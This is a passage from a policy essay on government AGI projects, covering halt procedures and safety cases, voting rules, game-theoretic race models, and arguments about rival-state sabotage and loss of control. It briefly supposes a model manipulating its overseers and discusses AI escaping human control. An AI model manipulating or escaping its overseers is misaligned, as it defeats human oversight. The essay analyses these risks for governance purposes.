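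Both sides were fairly open afterwards. AISI replayed its test under different conditions and published the results, Anthropic published assessments of its own incidents and of AISI's, and OpenAI let METR investigate. The legal consequences may differ more. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the company should have foreseen the attack. People can sue the British government for damages too, but criminal penalties are harder to apply to it. For example, Britain's workplace safety inspectors cannot prosecute a government department and can only issue a formal reprimand, called a Crown censure.

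### Safeguards inside a project

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a US government project to build AGI. Three of them are a division to plan for crises with other countries, a separate project to develop ways of verifying an international agreement, and limits on the use of AI to speed up AI research. The other four, on reporting, pauses, a board and audits, directly address the failures at NASA and the AEC.

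Under her plan, even a junior engineer who thought a model was becoming dangerous could halt its training. The engineer would contact a designated colleague, who would carry out the halt. That colleague would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer would have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams. If the warning was credible, it would reach the board and a senior official within several more hours. More senior people would have to approve a longer pause, which should limit sabotage by anyone who only wanted to delay the project. Toyota has a similar rule that lets any production-line worker stop the line.

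The project would also have to stop at fixed points: before training, after the main stage of training, before staff use the model for their own research, and before the model gets access to new systems. Each time, the technical team would present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe, and the board would have to approve it by a supermajority. A team that could not show its model was safe would have to wait, whereas at NASA engineers had to prove that Columbia was in danger.

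Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models much more capable than those of 2025, and expects the project would probably have to pause. A government impatient for results would be tempted to accept a weaker case instead, so the rule depends on the board's willingness to refuse one.

Staff who lost an argument with their managers could use a formal dissent process like the NRC's, in which a panel of three people, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement and the employee can appeal. In the AI project, a representative could argue the case to keep the employee anonymous. The project would also need legal protection for whistleblowers, because current law may not cover everyone who uses such a process. Urgent warnings would go through a channel modelled on the one American intelligence agencies use to alert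 the president, which cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour in its first year.

She would also have one team estimate the risk of a catastrophe and other people decide what to do about it. A manager who wants to launch has a motive to believe the risk is low, as NASA's managers believed about the foam. Separate auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would check whether the project followed its own rules and whether the rules worked.

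### Regulators and legislators outside the project

Most of these safeguards depend on people whom a president can dismiss. In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct in federal agencies. A judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate them. In May Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. In June he fired one of its members.

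A separate regulator would still be better than an AI lab that regulates itself. It should have the power to halt work at the public lab as well as at private ones. Since fines have little effect on a public body, it should also be able to name the managers responsible. In 1988, Congress set up a weaker version for the nuclear weapons plants, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It has up to five expert members, with no more than three from the same party. The Department of Energy must let the board into its plants and answer its recommendations, but may reject them, whereas the decisions of Hastings-Woodhouse's AI board would be binding.

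Legislators need access too, particularly if the project is secret. American law requires the defense secretary to report to Congress every year on the most closely guarded military programmes. For the most sensitive ones, the secretary can restrict some of the information to the senior member from each party on the relevant committees. A few busy politicians without technical staff would find it very hard to question a frontier lab's safety case. An AI project should at least have to brief legislators who can bring their own cleared experts and speak to dissenting engineers in private.

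Overseers with excellent access can still fail if they are too keen on what they oversee. From 1946 the law required the AEC to keep Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy fully informed, but many of the committee's members were keener on nuclear power than the agency was. In 1956 two of them proposed a bill to make the AEC build six pilot plants as fast as possible, and Congress only narrowly rejected it. Benson describes the committee, the AEC and the electricity companies as a "uranium triangle" that all benefited from the status quo. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees that were less friendly to the industry. Legislators overseeing an AI project should likewise come from several committees, and include some who don't want the project in their districts.

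### Voting rules in a multinational council

A project owned by several countries would need rules for deciding when to stop, and CERN's are only a partial guide. Each member country has one vote on CERN's council, which decides most matters by simple majority, though it tries to get close to unanimity. This works well for choosing experiments, but it would allow a simple majority to continue with a dangerous model. In the European institute that Petropoulos and colleagues propose, the member countries could overrule both boards of independent experts.

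Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for minor or reversible decisions and supermajorities for serious ones that may be irreversible. Much depends on which choice needs the supermajority. A minority of a council could keep a dangerous training run going if stopping it required two-thirds of the votes, but could stop the run if continuing required two-thirds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seven-member council is voting on a model with a dangerous flaw. Each member has a 60 per cent chance of noticing the flaw and voting against the model. If going ahead takes four votes, the council stops the model only when at least four members notice the flaw, which happens about 71 per cent of the time. If going ahead takes five votes, three objections are enough, and the chance of stopping the model rises to about 90 per cent.

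The stricter rule also blocks more safe models. If each member has a 20 per cent chance of objecting to a safe model, the council blocks it about 3 per cent of the time under the looser rule and 15 per cent under the stricter one. Those extra blocks are worth accepting when a mistake could be catastrophic and a delay would last a few months, but not for routine decisions, so a council should not use the same rule for everything.

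The calculation assumes that members judge independently, but they may not. If all seven rely on the same briefing from the project's managers, they may all miss the same flaw. Countries also have their own interests. One that expects a large share of the profits may vote to continue, while another may threaten to block a safe model until it gets a concession on something else. Members could reduce both problems by sending technical experts with fixed terms and their own staff, and by publishing the reasons for each vote where secrecy allows.

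The country that hosts the computers could still ignore the result. The other members would be better protected if their own staff had to help start each large training run. Britain and the United States had a similar arrangement for the Thor nuclear missiles stationed in England from 1959 to 1963. A British officer and an American officer held separate keys, and neither country could launch an armed missile without the other.

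## Whether a public project would slow or speed up AI development

A public project's internal rules would determine how carefully its staff worked. The project would also affect how rivals at home and abroad behaved and how soon somebody built AGI. Merging labs could reduce the pressure to cut corners, but it would also create the world's best-equipped AI builder and might frighten other countries into copying it.

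### The case for more caution

If a government merged its country's labs into one project, no domestic competitor could overtake the project during a pause. Its only rivals would be foreign, and if it were well ahead of them, it could use part of its lead to work on safety. With a twelve-month lead, it could stop for six months to investigate a warning sign and still be ahead.

The American lead over the best Chinese open-weight model is currently only about three months. Pooling the compute of the five leading American labs could lengthen it. At the end of 2025, they had about 3.5 times as much compute together as OpenAI had alone, a difference equal to roughly nine months of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. A merged project might therefore lead by about a year. This estimate assumes nobody steals the project's work, and it is probably too high because progress also depends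 on new methods.

### The case for more speed

The compute that lengthens the lead also allows larger training runs sooner. MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" would pay for runs three to ten times larger than the labs would otherwise attempt. If training runs grow fivefold a year, that would bring those runs forward by about 8 to 17 months. The project might test its models more carefully than a company would but still develop dangerous ones earlier. State money could also keep the work going through a financial slump that slowed private labs.

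Foreign rivals would probably respond to a public project. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin set up a committee with sweeping powers to build a Soviet bomb. Soviet physicists had been working on one since 1943, but with far fewer resources. Most of the world did not know about the Manhattan Project until it succeeded, whereas an AGI programme that Congress debated in public could provoke rivals years before it produced anything.

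Talk of a race can also weaken safety rules at home. Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz's argument that America will beat China by innovating faster, without European-style regulation. A trade group's leader cited the race to defend a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how competition affects safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and that team's safety level is the probability that the AI succeeds instead of causing a disaster.

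A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. The value it puts on a rival's success depends on its hostility, *e*. If *e* is 0, the team is just as happy for a rival to succeed, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own skill or the other's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. But a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.99 raises its chance of winning to about 51 per cent, and its expected payoff to about 0.505. The other team has the same reason to cut, and both continue until their safety reaches 0.5. If one team then cut its safety to 0.49, its expected payoff would be 0.51 × 0.49, or 0.2499, which is slightly less than the 0.25 it gets at 0.5. The race therefore ends in disaster half the time, and each team's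 expected payoff is 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it would have had if both had stayed completely safe.

When *n* teams don't know anyone's skill, safety settles at *µ* / (*e* × *n*), capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues also calculate safety when every team knows everyone's skill. The table applies their formulas with *µ* set at 1, so a team can make up any difference in skill by being completely reckless.

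| Number of teams | Skills unknown, *e* = 0.5 | Skills unknown, *e* = 1 | Skills known, *e* = 0.5 | Skills known, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 42% | 67% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 53% | 75% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% | 61% | 80% |

These results are not forecasts, because the model assumes that complete safety is possible, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that every pair of teams is equally hostile. The model also does not represent time, so it can show whether a race makes teams careless but not whether it makes AI arrive sooner.

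### What a public project changes in the model

In a hypothetical race between two American labs and one Chinese lab that don't know one another's skill, with hostility at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. That chance rises to 50 per cent if the US government adds a public lab, and falls to zero if it merges the two American labs instead.

The merger could still backfire by making China more hostile. If hostility rose to 1, the chance of disaster with two teams would be 50 per cent, higher than before the merger. At 0.75, the added hostility would cancel out the benefit of having fewer teams. In reality, American labs probably mind losing to each other less than losing to China, so a domestic merger would remove the milder rivalry and leave the more dangerous one.

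Learning more about rivals makes things worse in every row of the table. When all the teams know one another's skill, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses a safety level of 0.2, because any more would let a completely reckless rival overtake it, while a leader ahead by 0.8 chooses 0.8. This supports the argument that a long lead leaves time for safety work, but it also means that a government whose spies discovered a close rival would have a reason to take more risks.

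In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Labs have since learned a good deal about one another from released models and public benchmarks.

In the model, merging labs reduces the risk in most circumstances, but it can raise the risk in one case, when teams know only their own skill and skill matters much more than recklessness. Only weak teams then take chances, and a weak team seldom beats many competitors. With *µ* at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is about 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five.

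### Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two main premises of those who want to race but argue that these premises make racing irrational. The first is that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, would give the country that built it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive.

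War is the first danger. A government that accepted both premises would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project finished. The project could avoid this in three ways, but Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
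- The project might stay secret. But its data centres, power use and supply chains would probably give it away.
- Its rivals might be close enough to expect to win. But then the project would have no time to spare for safety.

Better security would not remove the danger, because rivals that could no longer keep up by stealing the project's work would have more reason to attack.

A project that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat the world's armies could also defeat its makers, though they don't estimate how likely a loss of control is. The AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very suddenly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. If the project did keep control, the few people in charge could overpower the democratic institutions that an American victory was supposed to protect.

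If these dangers are real, a country is better off holding back as long as its rival does too. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each of two countries gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. On these numbers, even fairly poor inspections could keep both countries out of a race.

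The conclusion depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If it were 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. A president who felt sure that American scientists could control a superintelligence might well see the choice this way. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore works only if leaders share their fear that winning the race would be dangerous.

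They give an example in which a rational government still decides to build superintelligence. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. Inspections would change its decision only if they brought China's chance below 10 per cent.

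Katzke and Futerman think such inspections are feasible because superintelligence would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Inspectors could also check those sites without learning much about a country's other military AI. But inspections would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with far fewer chips. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

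### Sabotage by rival states

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals would damage an American project before it finished. It argues that a superintelligence would threaten other countries whether or not its makers controlled it, so a rival would want to stop the project even if it trusted American engineers to control it.

They then argue that a rival could do so fairly easily. It would start by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or the model. If that failed, it could launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort it could fire missiles. Burying the data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could still strike during construction.

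Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that no country could expect to complete a bid for dominance. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it could delay superintelligence everywhere. If they are right, an American AGI project might slow AI development, but only because other countries would keep sabotaging the project.

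They describe the commission's proposal as a plan to gather chips and researchers in a desert compound and gain a "strategic monopoly". The commission actually recommended contracts with several companies and priority for their supplies, which would leave the work spread over many sites. A rival might find that less alarming, or might see little difference because the proposal includes the words "racing to and acquiring".

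Threatening sabotage is also a dangerous way to slow a race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. The strict security a public project needs to prevent theft could therefore leave a frightened rival with only violent options. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

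Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree in advance on how they would respond to a threatening project, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors distinguish them from sites that run ordinary AI services. A public project could make the inspections easier, because a government can open its own laboratory to foreign inspectors without first persuading several companies to expose their trade secrets.

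### Tegmark's objection and the commission's reply

Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, called the commission's plan a "suicide race" the day after it appeared (*Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, 2024). He argues that an AI better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could quickly improve itself. He says nobody knows how to control such a system, and people racing to build it would have no time to find out. They would also have strong reasons to hand more and more decisions to the AI. He believes whichever country won would lose control to its own AI.

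Researchers already use AI for a growing share of AI research, which gives some support to his first step. He overstates the agreement on the remaining steps. Many researchers take loss of control seriously, but they disagree about how hard AI will be to control, as Katzke and Futerman point out. Even so, the commission needs to explain how its plan would address loss of control, and citing "national security" doesn't explain that.

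Tegmark's objection applies to any lab that races to AGI, public or private. He supports what he calls "Tool AI", systems that strengthen science, industry and defence without escaping human control. His objection would not apply to a public project that built only such tools.

Two commissioners, Michael Kuiken and Randall Schriver, defended the plan to Axios in early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many Americans with the quality of its models. Kuiken said the United States should always assume China might be further ahead than it seemed, and not wait for intelligence agencies to confirm it. He acknowledged the risk of losing control, but said he would rather the American government had AGI than the Chinese government. Schriver worried more about complacency while China surged ahead than about a lack of regulation.

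Their reply has some merit. If China is going to build AGI whatever America does, holding back would lose America the lead without preventing the danger. But Kuiken's rule is to assume the worst without waiting for evidence, and under that rule no evidence could justify slowing down. The rule also doesn't account for the possibility that an American project would persuade China to start one.

### Is there a Chinese state project to build AGI?

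The commission's 2024 report offered no evidence that there was one. It mentioned AGI only in the passages that recommended racing to build it.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many of the plan's targets were industrial, such as an AI sector worth a trillion yuan, and none was to build a superintelligence.

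More recent evidence also suggests that China's AI efforts are aimed mainly at the economy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that limits on Chinese industry and the government's priorities have pushed developers towards other kinds of progress. Similarly, *Two Loops* (2026), published by the commission (USCC), describes a strategy of spreading open models through Chinese factories, which then produce data for better industrial AI. That strategy depends less on the most advanced chips than a sprint to AGI would.

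The Chinese state is still deeply involved in AI. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report with another committee that China deliberately releases open-weight models to make other countries dependent on them, with support from state policy and capital. In November the USCC reported that China had proposed restricting exports of frontier models, so Beijing evidently regards the best ones as strategic assets. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, openly aim to build AGI.

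None of this is evidence of a Chinese Manhattan Project. China could be running one in secret, but Katzke and Futerman's point about data centres applies there as well. If the United States could not hide such a project, China would struggle to hide one too, so the lack of public evidence is some evidence that no such project exists. It would be weaker evidence if the work took place inside companies' existing data centres.

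In late 2026, China most likely has strong AI companies with state support, but no state crash programme to reach AGI first. The commissioners are right that China will keep developing AI, but they have not shown that it will race to superintelligence regardless of what America does.

### What happened when Germany dropped out of the atomic race

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, an American scientific intelligence team called Alsos captured German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near building a bomb.

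The work continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, and historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their bomb in July. Oppenheimer later testified that the laboratory never worked harder to speed up the work than after the surrender.

The war with Japan gave officials a new reason to finish the bomb, but Japan was not close to building one, so the project was no longer a race. In July, about 70 scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused published surrender terms, but it did not reach him before the attack on Hiroshima. Common Dreams argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent.

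By 1945 the Manhattan Project had an enormous lead, and its leaders used it to finish sooner. This weakens the claim that a government would slow down once it had a comfortable lead, although one case can't show how every crash programme would behave, and a peacetime project would face less pressure. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) finds that today's AI developers give some of the same reasons for continuing as the atomic scientists did.

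An AGI project might be even harder to stop than the Manhattan Project, which had a clear goal. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) points out that AI has no comparable endpoint. After each model, the managers could propose a better one, and they could always point to a rival's progress to justify it.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticises the wider habit of comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, for example, has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: who has the authority to act, how safety works, and what the Manhattan Project label implies. She argues that examining them shows why the US government needs time and space to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. A sprint would leave the government less time and space to do so.

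She does find the nuclear comparison useful for thinking about authority. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a powerful model. A launch kills people directly, whereas a model does damage when many users misuse it. Her concern also applies to a public project, because moving the decision from a chief executive to a president would still leave it with one person.

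Tooze (2026) also objects, in *Against historic normalization*, that such analogies are falsely comforting. People who compare AI with the nuclear arms race know that the world survived that race and may assume it will survive this one.

### When caution would outweigh speed

A long lead helps only if the project has already committed to using some of it for safety. Its founding law could require a pause after certain test results, whatever foreign rivals were doing. Without such a rule, the managers could use every month of the lead to build a stronger model, as the Manhattan Project's leaders used theirs to build the bomb. Even a sincere commitment would be hard to keep with a lead of only three months.

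The effect also depends on how many labs merge. A project that absorbed all the leading American labs would end most of the domestic race. One that absorbed two of five would leave three competitors trying to catch up with a stronger rival. A public lab that absorbed none would only add a competitor.

Foreign rivals would also need a way to check that the project was obeying an agreed limit, such as a maximum size for training runs, and the project would need to check the same of them. Knowing how capable the project's models were would not be enough, and in the Armstrong model it would make matters worse. Inspectors who could verify compliance without copying the project's methods would do more to reduce the pressure to race than spying would.

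A project's stated mission affects both its staff and its rivals. President Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission described it as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. As CAFE points out, he could have compared it to a scientific programme such as Apollo or the Human Genome Project instead. Genesis is mostly about science, but the comparison could make a foreign government suspect a weapons programme. A mission to beat China would also make it harder for a manager to defend a delay.

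By these tests, the commission's programme would almost certainly speed up AI development, because it would merge no labs, require no inspections and aim to win the race. Intelsat for AGI would end more of the domestic competition, but its much larger training runs would probably lead to powerful AI sooner. Its effect on safety would depend on whether its members used their lead to pause. MAGIC would slow development if the major powers joined and accepted its limit on training. If China refused to join, the members would have to choose between holding back alone and raising the limit.
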